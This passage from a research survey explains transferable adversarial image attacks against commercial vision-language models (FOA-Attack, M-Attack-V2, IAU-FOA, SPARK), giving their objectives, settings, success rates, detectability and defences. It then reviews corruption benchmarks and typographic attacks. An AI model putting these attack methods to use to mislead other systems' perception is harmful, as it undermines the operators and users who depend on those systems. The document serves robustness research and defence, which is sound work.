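M-Attack still compares one summary vector per crop, which says little about where things are or how the parts of a scene differ. FOA-Attack adds the vectors of the individual patches. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe how this method, their own earlier one, works. It groups the source's patch vectors into K clusters and does the same for the target. It then pairs the clusters by optimal transport, a way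 of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the cluster centres, the method finds the table of weights P that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)), with every row and every column of P summing to 1/K

Suppose the target image shows a cat on a sofa, with one cluster for each. Source cluster A is at a distance of 0.2 from the cat and 0.6 from the sofa, while source cluster B is at 0.3 and 0.9. Both are closer to the cat, but the column constraint stops them from both matching it, which would leave the sofa unmatched. Pairing A with the sofa and B with the cat gives a smaller total distance (0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9) than the reverse (0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1), so the optimisation pulls A towards the sofa and B towards the cat.

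FOA-Attack performs modestly better than M-Attack. Jia and colleagues tested both on six commercial models with the same surrogates and 1,000 image pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the average attack success rate was 39.7% for FOA-Attack and 34.8% for M-Attack.

### Why overlapping crops give unrelated gradients

M-Attack-V2 addresses a weakness in M-Attack's optimisation. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from two successive crops in M-Attack had a cosine similarity of almost zero, even though the crops usually share most of their pixels and their gradients should largely agree on the shared area. Even with the target held fixed, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the crops overlapped on less than 80% of the total area they covered.

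They trace this to the fixed grid on which a vision transformer divides its input. If one crop starts five pixels further right than another, every patch contains a different set of pixels, which changes the patch vectors, the attention between them, and the gradient for every pixel. The gradient is also concentrated in narrow spikes. When the spikes in one gradient are a few pixels away from those in the other, large values are multiplied by small ones and the cosine is close to zero. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides the same filters across the image, kept a consistent gradient pattern when the crops overlapped heavily.

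If the gradients for two crops are orthogonal, a small step along one gradient barely changes the loss for the other crop. Much of each M-Attack step is therefore specific to a crop that will not come up again.

Zhao and colleagues write the gradient for crop k as gₖ = μ + ξₖ, where μ is the part common to all crops and ξₖ is particular to one. Averaging K crops keeps μ and reduces the rest. If σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ the average correlation between the ξ terms of different crops, the variance of the average is at most

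σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops, the variance drops to 10% if they are uncorrelated, but only to 19% if ρ = 0.1. At that ρ, no number of crops can bring this bound below 10%. The second term is noise that the crops share, because ρ describes what is left after μ has been subtracted. The paper instead presents this term as useful direction that averaging preserves.

Cropping the target causes a different difficulty, because it changes the vector that the noise should approach. M-Attack-V2 therefore keeps at least 90% of the target in view and adds P related photographs, which it retrieves from the COCO collection by their similarity to the target. The full objective is to minimise

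(1/K) Σₖ [ L(f(Tₖ(x + δ)), y₀) + (λ/P) Σₚ L(f(Tₖ(x + δ)), yₚ) ]

Here Tₖ is a random crop of the source, y₀ is the target's embedding, yₚ is the embedding of a related photograph, and L falls as two embeddings become more similar. The standard settings are K = 10, P = 2 and λ = 0.3, so the two related photographs together have 30% of the target's weight. The method averages this loss over its surrogates and carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. With these changes, the similarity between successive gradients rises to about 0.2.

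The choice of surrogates matters as much as the optimisation. These are the ASRs that Zhao and colleagues obtained with different sets of CLIP encoders:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two with 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two with 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four with mixed patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

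A tester who used only the first pair would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was robust. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to patch size, which is plausible, but the encoders also differ in size and training data. They chose the mixed set because it did well on all three closed models, so the method is not entirely independent of the models it attacks, even though it doesn't query them when computing each image.

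### Results on the models of late 2026

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported results on six newer closed models, which they had not used to select the surrogates. The budget was 16 and the threshold 0.3. The main comparison used 100 image pairs, and a larger one used 1,000 pairs on five of the models.

| Closed model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
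| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 22% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 92% | 95% | 88% |

The 1,000-pair figures are safer to quote where they exist, because with 100 pairs the standard error of a rate near 60% is about five percentage points. The paper's comparison of budgets also gives different values for M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 16, with 68% on GPT-6 Astra and 58% on GPT-6 Luna. The two values for Luna differ by 18 points, which is hard to explain by chance.

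M-Attack-V2 leads in every column of the larger comparison, so the ranking of methods is much more reliable than any single rate. Removing the averaging over crops lowered the ASR by 14 points on Luna and 11 on Astra, and removing the related photographs as well lowered it by 26 and 19. The carried-over gradients helped on Luna, but on Astra the ASR was two points higher without them.

OpenAI's models have become harder to fool. The original M-Attack reached 98% on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra, though a different judge scored the GPT-5 results. OpenAI doesn't publish how these models process images, so the cause is unknown. The GPT-6 models' visual features may resemble CLIP's less than their predecessors' did. One clue is that adding two surrogates of other kinds, the small VLM InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, raised M-Attack-V2's rate from 60% to 73% on Astra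 and from 61% to 75% on Sol.

### How much noise it takes, and who can see it

M-Attack-V2's success depends strongly on the budget:

| Closed model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

White-box noise works with a much smaller budget. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, a budget of 2 was enough to ruin LLaVA-1.5's captions. That attack was untargeted, which makes it easier, but the contrast gives some idea of how much more noise an attacker needs without the gradients.

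Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people notice the noise. Participants viewed 25 perturbed and 25 unmodified images in random order and labelled each one. At a budget of 16, they recognised 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly suspected only 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they recognised 27.4% and wrongly suspected 6.9%. The paper emphasises that 58% of the perturbed images went unnoticed at the higher budget, even though the participants knew what to look for. But about 95% of the images they labelled as perturbed at that budget were in fact perturbed, so the noise is visible in a good share of pictures. Zhao and colleagues did not test a budget of 4, where the noise is presumably hardest to see and the attack is weakest.

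In another experiment, participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four methods, and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images, 30% of the M-Attack images and 84% of those from AnyAttack, an older method that generates noise with a trained network. All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to choose half, so these percentages rank the methods but don't measure how often people would notice each method's perturbations.

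### Looser matching and changes of lighting

IAU-FOA, which Jia and colleagues published in October 2026, extends FOA-Attack. In the cat-and-sofa example, optimal transport forced a match for every source cluster. This is a drawback when a cluster has no good match, because the noise is then optimised for an accidental resemblance in one surrogate. IAU-FOA replaces the strict constraints with penalties. It rates each source cluster by its highest similarity to any target cluster and relaxes the penalty for those with low ratings, so a poorly matched piece of background can count for less in the matching.

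The method also simulates differences in exposure and lighting. In every step it makes five copies of the perturbed image at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original brightness, multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and averages the gradients. Finally, it gives more weight to surrogates whose similarity to the target has recently grown.

Removing the lighting changes lowered the average attack success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the matching of local features lowered it to 69.2%. Going back to strict optimal transport lowered it by only 4.3 points, and weighting the surrogates equally lowered it by 5.5. In Li and colleagues' tests, colour variation could not replace cropping, but here it is added to spatial transformations and raises the success rate considerably.

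All of these figures come from 100 pairs that appear to be easier than average. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six models. Two rival methods also scored about ten points lower on the full set, so the drop is probably due more to the choice of pairs than to any tuning of IAU-FOA to them.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried the method on five models that had played no part in choosing its settings. They used 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16, GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold of 0.5:

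| Closed model | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 66.7% |

Both methods used the same five surrogates, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Jia and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 models, so IAU-FOA may not reach 66.7% on them. These rates also don't depend on choosing targets that already resembled the source. On the six models of the main comparison, the average CLIP similarity between source and target was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones.

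### Cleaning the image first

A company could process every incoming image to disrupt any noise in it. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG compression at quality 75 and diffusion purification, in which an image generator removes random noise that the defender has deliberately added. The tests covered three older models, at a budget of 16:

| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
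| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression hardly helped, except on Gemini. Strong purification stopped nearly every attack, but it comes close to drawing a new picture.

Jia and colleagues tested the same JPEG compression and five other treatments on 100 pairs, and found that IAU-FOA remained largely effective. Its average ASR of 85.5% fell to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 77.8% when they reduced the colour depth to four bits per channel. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. The most effective treatment, a trained purification network called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

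Neither paper measures how much the processing harms descriptions of clean images, which a defender also needs to know. A filter that removes fine noise can also remove small print. The experiments probably also overstate how well the defences work, since the noise was not optimised to survive any particular filter.

### Making the optimisation cheaper

Better transfer has required a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 takes only 9.4% longer per image than M-Attack, but they timed it with two crops per step, and their main results use ten. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that the ten-crop version needs 1,366 trillion operations per image. PRAFAttack, a method that also matches the encoders' intermediate layers, needs 57 trillion.

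Most of these methods optimise the noise from scratch for each image pair. SPARK, which Shahgir and colleagues introduced in November 2026, instead trains a network to generate the noise, using 50,400 pairs from 800 ImageNet classes. The network takes the source image, the target's embeddings and the current noise, predicts an improvement, and repeats this four times with the same weights. The result can be used as is or as the starting point for another method.

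With three surrogates and a threshold of 0.5, PRAFAttack reached an average ASR of 61.6% on six open VLMs after 300 steps from a random start. Starting from SPARK's proposal, it reached 63.4% after 50 steps and 69.0% after 300. After 600 steps, it reached 70.2% from SPARK's proposal and 66.8% from a random start. SPARK's proposal also improved M-Attack-V2 by 15.3 points after 300 steps, although SPARK's network was trained on PRAFAttack's loss.

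Without further optimisation, SPARK's noise fooled the models 53.4% of the time, using less than a hundredth of PRAFAttack's computation. This rate fell to 40.8% on ImageNet classes absent from the network's training data and to 19.9% on ObjectNet, a separate photo collection. The noise therefore generalises much less well when used directly than when used as a starting point for optimisation, where it still gave a benefit of 9.0 points on ObjectNet.

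SPARK also improved attacks on closed models. When PRAFAttack with five surrogates started from SPARK's proposal, its attack success rate rose from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon. The average gain was 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 on the six open models with the same surrogates. On ObjectNet photographs, the attack succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in only 17.3% of cases.

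Training the network also takes compute. Shahgir and colleagues calculate that the savings offset this after about 22,000 images, assuming the more compute-intensive, five-surrogate version of PRAFAttack and a reduction from 300 steps to 100. The same calculation for the three-surrogate version, going from 300 steps to 50, puts the break-even point at roughly 280,000 images. SPARK therefore suits perturbing large collections, for instance to protect pictures against automated scraping, one of the uses the paper proposes. A tester with a few thousand images would save no compute by training the network, but could use the published weights.

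### When a reasoning model notices something odd

In 2025, Li and colleagues found little sign that reasoning before answering helps a model catch the manipulation. M-Attack fooled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 94% of cases, against 95% for GPT-4o, and the reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini were also about as vulnerable as the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning taking place in text, after the vision component has produced misleading features.

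OpenAI's o3 is a better test because it can inspect parts of an image while it reasons. M-Attack-V2 still had an attack success rate of 98% on it. Zhao and colleagues report that o3 either answered without visible reasoning, reasoned briefly, or zoomed in. In their example of zooming in, o3 marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final description was still close to the target image.

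Zooming in may not help much against this method. M-Attack-V2 optimises the noise so that random, enlarged crops of the image resemble the target, and a model that zooms in sees that kind of crop. However, the evidence on o3's behaviour is only a handful of examples, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often it noticed an artefact or whether noticing made the attack less likely to succeed. More reasoning made no clear difference on GPT-5, where the ASR was 100% at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. They ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so it's still unknown whether longer reasoning would protect those models.

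## How much do ordinary image distortions harm these models?

Vision-language models receive blurred, dark and badly compressed pictures every day, even when no one is attacking them. In the largest test of such distortions, accuracy on a set of everyday visual questions fell by three points or less for about three quarters of the combinations of model and distortion. It fell by 20 to 34 points for a few, and how bad a picture looks to a person is only a rough guide to which distortions cause these large drops.

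### How a corruption test works

To build a corruption test, a tester picks types of distortion, fixes a few strengths for each, and applies them to every image in an existing question set, leaving the questions and answer key unchanged. The method comes from ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019 for image classifiers. *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim et al., 2025) describes ImageNet-C as having 19 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity.

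VLM-RobustBench, a benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, raises the number of distortion types to 49. It applies 42 of them at low, mid and high severity and the other seven, such as flips and colour inversion, at a single setting, for a total of 133 settings. Many distortions have a random part, such as the position of snowflakes. The software sets the random seed from the image's number, so every model is tested on the same distorted images, but the snowflakes vary from image to image.

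The benchmark uses a fifth of each question set because running 133 settings on every question would take a lot of compute. This leaves 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten options each. The models reply with a single letter.

The paper's March 2026 version covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The later ICML version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Saxena and colleagues report the same main results in both versions. The detailed figures below come from the March version and are averages over the nine models that answer without reasoning first.

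On clean images, these nine models answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of MMBench questions correctly, and between 31.2% and 42.0% of MMMU-Pro questions. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. MMBench is therefore much better for measuring damage to vision, because distorting an image has little effect on accuracy when a model hardly needs the image to answer.

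### Which distortions do the damage

At low severity, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and distortion cost one point or less on MMBench. At high severity, only 94 did. Losses above 10 points occurred in 2 combinations at low severity, 9 at mid and 38 at high. These are the average losses on MMBench for two of the families, in percentage points:

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL: low | mid | high | InternVL3.5: low | mid | high |
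|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarising | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
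| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Elastic distortion warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Zoom blur smears it outwards from the centre, solarising inverts the brighter colour values, and shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already found zoom blur to be the most harmful image corruption for an earlier generation of models.

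Molmo2-8B had the largest loss, 33.9 points, under the strongest upsampling. The largest loss from elastic distortion was 28.8 points, for InternVL3.5-8B. JPEG compression had almost no effect, even at quality 20, where the blocks are plainly visible.

The model families differ in which distortions harm them. Strong shot noise lowered the scores of Gemma 3 and the InternVL3.5 models by more than 12 points, but those of the Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 models by between 5 and 6. Model size explains little of this difference, since Gemma 3 has 12 billion parameters and the smallest Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 models have 4 billion.

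A small average loss can hide larger losses on the questions that best test robustness. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the answers to many benchmark questions hardly change under any corruption, so those questions are weak evidence of robustness. It also discusses cases where mild corruption raises accuracy. In VLM-RobustBench, such gains on MMBench average 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions, and Saxena and colleagues sensibly do not read much into them.

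### Does a worse-looking image do more harm?

Saxena and colleagues put the most emphasis on the mismatch between how severe a distortion looks and how much harm it does. In their main example, low-severity glass blur, which makes a picture look slightly rough, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points. The strongest darkening, which reduces brightness to a tenth and leaves the picture almost black, lowered them by 1.6 points. One of the paper's tables gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models under the same darkening, but that figure can't be right, because only about 3% of the models' answers changed from right to wrong.

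Within a single type of distortion, however, severity predicts harm fairly well on MMBench and less well on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity level and accuracy loss averages 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 would mean that every step up in severity did more harm. A higher level did less harm than a lower one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

Saxena and colleagues attribute these reversals to real model behaviour, on the grounds that the seeds are fixed. But fixed seeds only remove randomness from the distortions, and the questions are still a sample. A difference of one question out of 532 is enough to count as a reversal. Since most losses on MMMU-Pro are small, many of its reversals are probably due to chance.

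Glass blur is the clearest reversal, with more harm at low severity than at high on both question sets. It shuffles pixels within small neighbourhoods and also smooths the image. The only setting the paper lists for it is the smoothing strength, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the shuffling is the same at every level, the higher levels smooth the scrambled pixels more, so the "low" version may be the roughest of the three, which could explain the reversal.

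The comparison across types has another difficulty. Saxena and colleagues set the severity levels by judgement, and no one measured whether "high" darkening looks as bad to people as "high" blur. A pilot study by Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, comes closer to a fair comparison. They adjusted 18 distortions until each had the same four distances from the clean image on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, computed from a neural network's features. Six models then answered 100 questions about images containing text. The table gives the average share of clean accuracy that some of the distortions removed:

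| Distortion | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Elastic distortion | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Brightness | 6% |
| Contrast | 4% |
| Fog | 4% |
| Frost | 2% |

At equal LPIPS distance, some distortions did more than twenty times as much harm as others. This is better evidence of the mismatch than the dark photograph, although the sample is small and LPIPS only approximates human judgement. The results also match VLM-RobustBench's on which distortions are mild, except for pixelation, which does far more harm when the answer depends on reading small letters.

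### What does "upsampling" do to the picture?

Upsampling is the most harmful of all 133 settings. This is odd, because upsampling normally means enlarging an image by adding new pixels between the old ones, which loses nothing. In the earlier example of the striped shoe, a fourfold enlargement turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The paper gives little detail about this distortion beyond its scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. Gemma 3 resizes every image to the same square, so a picture enlarged six times and then shrunk to that square would look almost the same as the original shrunk to it. Yet Gemma lost 32.1 points. The cause can't be a loss of fine detail from shrinking the picture and enlarging it again, because the benchmark's separate downsampling distortion lowered Gemma's score by only 8.8 points at its strongest setting, which shrinks images to 15% of their size.

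The most likely explanation is that the software enlarges the picture and then crops it back to its original size. At a factor of 6, this would leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene. The losses fit this explanation because they rise steeply with the factor and, at the highest factor, remove about two thirds of the benefit of having an image. If the software does crop the picture, upsampling often removes the evidence for the correct answer, and the 34-point figure does not measure fragility.

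This matters for the paper's conclusion that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Across the whole benchmark, 58 combinations of model and setting lower the MMBench score by more than 10 points, and Saxena and colleagues attribute 38 of them (65.5%) to spatial and resampling distortions. Upsampling at mid and high severity accounts for 18 of these. Strong elastic distortion accounts for another nine and is better evidence, because it keeps the whole scene in the picture. But it can make text in the image illegible, and no one tested how well people answer the same questions about the distorted images.

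### Flips and inverted colours

Inverting the colours lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points, almost as much as the 10.3 points for a vertical flip. The vertical flip did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded distortions did at high severity. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models have strong expectations about which way up a picture should be, and that perception tasks depend on absolute colour. But inversion, like the flips discussed earlier, changes some of the correct answers, for example by turning a red car cyan.

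Like inversion, swapping the colour channels changes the correct answer to questions about hue, for instance by turning red objects blue, but it lowered scores in the benchmark by only 3.2 points. Converting the picture to greyscale, which removes hue completely, lowered them by the same amount. Questions about hue therefore seem to explain at most about a third of the drop from inversion. Inversion also swaps black and white, which the other two operations leave alone, so questions about black or white objects account for a further, unknown share. The rest probably comes from real difficulty with pictures that look like photographic negatives.

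Some other distortions can also make the answer key wrong. Averaged over the nine models, the MMBench category with the largest loss is image style, at 5.3 points. Solarising or inverting a photograph may change its style, in which case a model that correctly identifies the new style is marked wrong.

The benchmark offers less evidence about flips. On MMBench, rotating the picture by 30 degrees is not among the five most harmful high-severity distortions for any of the nine models. Such a rotation leaves most answers about left, right, top and bottom intact and keeps writing readable, whereas a flip reverses positions and produces mirror writing. This suggests that changed answers and mirrored text cause much of the damage from flips, but it could also mean that 30 degrees is too small a rotation to cause trouble. The rotation test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, did separate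 the questions whose answers depend on orientation, and many answers to the other questions still changed. Models therefore do depend on pictures being upright, but how much this contributes to the 10.3 points is unknown.

None of this affects glass blur or darkening, which leave nearly all answers unchanged, so the comparison between those two stands.

### Reading text, charts and tables

Usama and colleagues applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severities each, to the images in two question sets. This produced TextVQA-C, which has questions about text in photographs, and GQA-C, which has questions about objects and how they relate. They ran all 190 evaluations on LLaVA-1.5, so the results show only how one older model fails.

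The most harmful distortions differed by task. Defocus blur and snow harmed reading most, while frost and impulse noise, which scatters black and white pixels over the picture, most harmed answers to questions about objects. Motion blur and changes in brightness hardly affected those answers. This makes sense because motion blur can leave a car recognisable while making the strokes of a small letter run together.

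Frost was one of the worst distortions for objects in this test but the mildest of the 18 in the pilot study by Cheng and colleagues. The two tests used different models, questions and versions of frost. The pilot generated the ice crystals from a mathematical noise pattern and kept the result close to the clean image. Two benchmarks can use the same name for different distortions, so a ranking from one may not hold in the other.

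After the pilot, Cheng and colleagues built OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning. One part has 482 questions about documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and written mathematics, and the other has 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They kept five distortions (glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow and "color shift"), each at three strengths. They chose distortions that did substantial harm in the pilot and separated strong models from weak ones, so the results overstate the effect of a typical distortion.

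For each model, they report the accuracy under the most harmful of the 15 settings as a fraction of clean accuracy. Averaged over 18 systems, this fraction was 0.826 for documents and scenes and 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. Multiplying it by each model's clean accuracy gives the accuracy that remained:

| Model | Documents, clean | Documents, worst | Charts, clean | Charts, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
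| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 74.3% | 71.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 59.7% | 71.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 69.7% | 78.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 41.7% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9% | 49.9% | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 46.8% | 55.5% | 40.9% |

On charts, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest score of all 18 systems on clean images but scored well below Gemini 3 Flash under the worst distortion, so high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. On documents, the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash was the steadiest system, losing about five points at worst.

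Color shift was one of the main causes of the large losses on charts. At its strongest, it removed more than 40% of some models' clean accuracy. It is a spatial distortion that moves the red, green and blue layers of the picture three to five pixels apart without changing their values. This splits a thin line or a small digit into coloured fringes. Some of the smallest labels may be hard for people to read as well.

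Transcribing the image first did not make the answers more robust to distortion. Cheng and colleagues also tested a pipeline in which a text-recognition program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, transcribes the image and GPT-5.1 answers from the transcript alone. On documents, the pipeline kept 75% of its clean accuracy under the worst distortion, while GPT-5.1 kept 88% when given the image directly. On clean charts, the pipeline scored only 26.4%, presumably because a transcript leaves out most of what a chart shows.

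Real pictures often have several defects at once. In a small trial with GPT-5.1 on the document questions, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. For most other pairs, the combined loss was closer to the sum, and for a few it was smaller than the sum. Many of these losses amount to only 10 to 30 questions, so the ratios are rough.

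### What reasoning can recover

Reasoning before answering helps less than the clean scores suggest, but more than Cheng and colleagues' presentation implies. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to think step by step about the charts, its clean accuracy rose from 49.4% to 76.1%, while the fraction of that accuracy it kept under the worst distortion fell from 0.632 to 0.594. They conclude that such prompting does not reliably prevent worst-case failures. In absolute terms, however, accuracy under the worst distortion rose from 31% to 45%.

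In VLM-RobustBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B loses nearly all of its advantage over the ordinary version under the strongest upsampling. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the reasoning version scored 50.0% and the ordinary version 35.2%. With the upsampling, they scored 26.9% and 26.3%. This would be expected if upsampling crops away most of the scene, because reasoning cannot recover a diagram that is no longer in the picture.

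### Why some distortions hurt more than others

Part of the damage occurs in the vision encoder, before any language model is involved. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six encoders from the CLIP and DINOv2 families with nine distortions. For each image, they computed the embeddings of the clean version and of versions distorted at several strengths, then found the smallest ball that contains them all. The ball's radius ranges from 0, when the distortion has no effect on the embedding, to 1, when the embeddings are spread evenly around the whole space.

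Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this radius grew. A CLIP classifier that scored 68.4% on clean ImageNet photographs lost 9.4 points under glass blur, 8.3 under defocus blur and 7.0 under frost, averaged over the distortion strengths. It lost 3.3 points under JPEG compression, 2.1 under brightness changes and 1.1 under contrast changes. Glass blur is again among the most harmful distortions and brightness among the least, although this classifier has no language model that could misinterpret a question or answer it from the wording alone.

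Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way a vision transformer divides an image into a fixed grid of square patches. A distortion that rearranges pixels within these squares may produce patches unlike any in the training data, while darkening keeps the arrangement intact. VLM-RobustBench contains no experiment that tests this hypothesis.

The best available comparison is evidence against the grid being the main cause. Liu and colleagues compared CLIP's transformers with CLIP encoders of similar size built on the convolutional ResNet, which has no such grid. If the grid were the main cause, the ResNets' embeddings should have moved less, but the transformers' moved less under all nine distortions, including glass blur and elastic distortion. The comparison is imperfect because encoders differ in how widely they spread their embeddings, so the same amount of movement may matter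 more for one than for another.

The effect of patch size is also unclear. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues tested CLIP variants on six kinds of images, including medical scans, satellite pictures and photographs of food. Smaller patches and higher resolution helped on some kinds but not on others. Larger models were more robust, whereas in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the embeddings of larger CLIP models generally moved more. One likely reason is that Koddenbrock and colleagues counted changed predictions and errors, and an embedding can move some distance without changing the predicted class.

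Saxena and colleagues also blame the traces that resampling leaves in an image, but their results make this doubtful as a general cause. Downsampling and pixelation both resample the image, yet even at their strongest they lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 and 6.1 points, compared with 28.7 for upsampling.

Usama and colleagues look instead at spatial frequency, the scale of detail in an image. They argue that transformers favour low frequencies (broad shapes and gradual changes) over fine detail. This fits the finding that motion blur, which removes fine detail, hardly affects answers to questions about objects. It fits less well with the damage from impulse noise, which changes isolated pixels and leaves broad shapes visible.

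Training data may explain more than any of these. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) notes that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because such images often appear in the training data. The internet has many compressed, dark and overexposed photographs but very few with locally shuffled pixels or rubber-sheet warping. In VLM-RobustBench, the least harmful distortions are mostly of the familiar kind, and the most harmful are mostly of the rare kind.

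One experiment shows that training can at least reduce the sensitivity. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on 20,000 photographs, rewarding it for giving a JPEG-compressed picture the same embedding as the original. Compression then shifted the embeddings less, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But this training explicitly optimized for stability, whereas ordinary training only incidentally includes compressed pictures. A direct test would train the same model with and without glass-blurred images and compare how much accuracy each version loses under glass blur.

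## What happens when the change to the image carries meaning?

Blur and noise make a picture harder to see. A handwritten label, a fold or an unusual scene also gives the viewer something to interpret. A wrong answer can then mean that the model misperceived the object or that it gave weight to something else in the picture. The best-studied case is a wrong word placed next to an object. Most of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders choose the word over the object more than half the time, while GPT-4o chooses the object 97% of the time. Newer models still often base their answers on writing in the image when it bears directly on the question.

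### How a wrong label shifts the embedding

A typographic attack places misleading writing in an image. In an example from *SCAM* by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), a handwritten note next to a clock reads "taxi". A matching model gives "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%.

CLIP's embedding of a photograph also reflects any writing in it. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) describes the word as pushing the image's embedding towards its meaning. With invented numbers, the clock's photograph might have a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the text "clock" and 0.15 with "taxi". If the note changes these to 0.23 and 0.26, the classification changes to "taxi", although the image still matches "clock" fairly well.

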